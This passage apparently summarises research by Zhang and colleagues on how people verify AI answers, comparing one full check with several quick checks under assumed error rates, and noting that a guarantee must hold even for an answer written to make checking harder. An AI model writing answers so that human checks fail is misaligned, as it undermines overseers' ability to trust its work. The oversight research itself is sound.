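The five quick tests take the same total effort as the full check and meet both targets, while the full check misses the first. But this result depends on the assumed error rates, and the researchers didn't test it on people. If the full check placed half as much load on the person, it would let through at most 3.4% of false claims and meet both targets too. Greater expertise works in the same direction in their model, so experts may not need the smaller checks. That fits the programming study, where splitting the task helped when the original was hard for the person doing it.

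Extra time also has a drawback in this model if people spend it on more checks, because each check is another chance to reject a true claim. In a separate example with assumed values, the longest review that met both targets grew only from four checks to ten when total effort increased ninefold.

The hardest condition to satisfy is knowing the value of *q*. The quick test works because any error in the multiplication has a good chance of showing up in it, but many errors are easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, of which only one might be violated. If the organiser checks requirements at random and carries out 90% of the checks correctly, it takes 332 passes to reach the 5% target. Checking each requirement once would be far more sensible. A single wrong step in a written solution is hard to find for the same reason, so when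 the solution is short enough to read, reading all of it is better than spot-checking.

Legibility should affect *c*, because clearer answers should make checks easier to carry out. But the guarantee requires a value of *c* that holds for any answer the model might give, including an accurate one written in a way that makes the check harder. An average across people or tasks cannot establish such a value, so the main study's results could not provide one even for its own contractors. Zhang and colleagues propose a human study that would at least show how *c* varies. It would randomly assign people with similar expertise to either one full review or a series of smaller checks, with the same total time for each.
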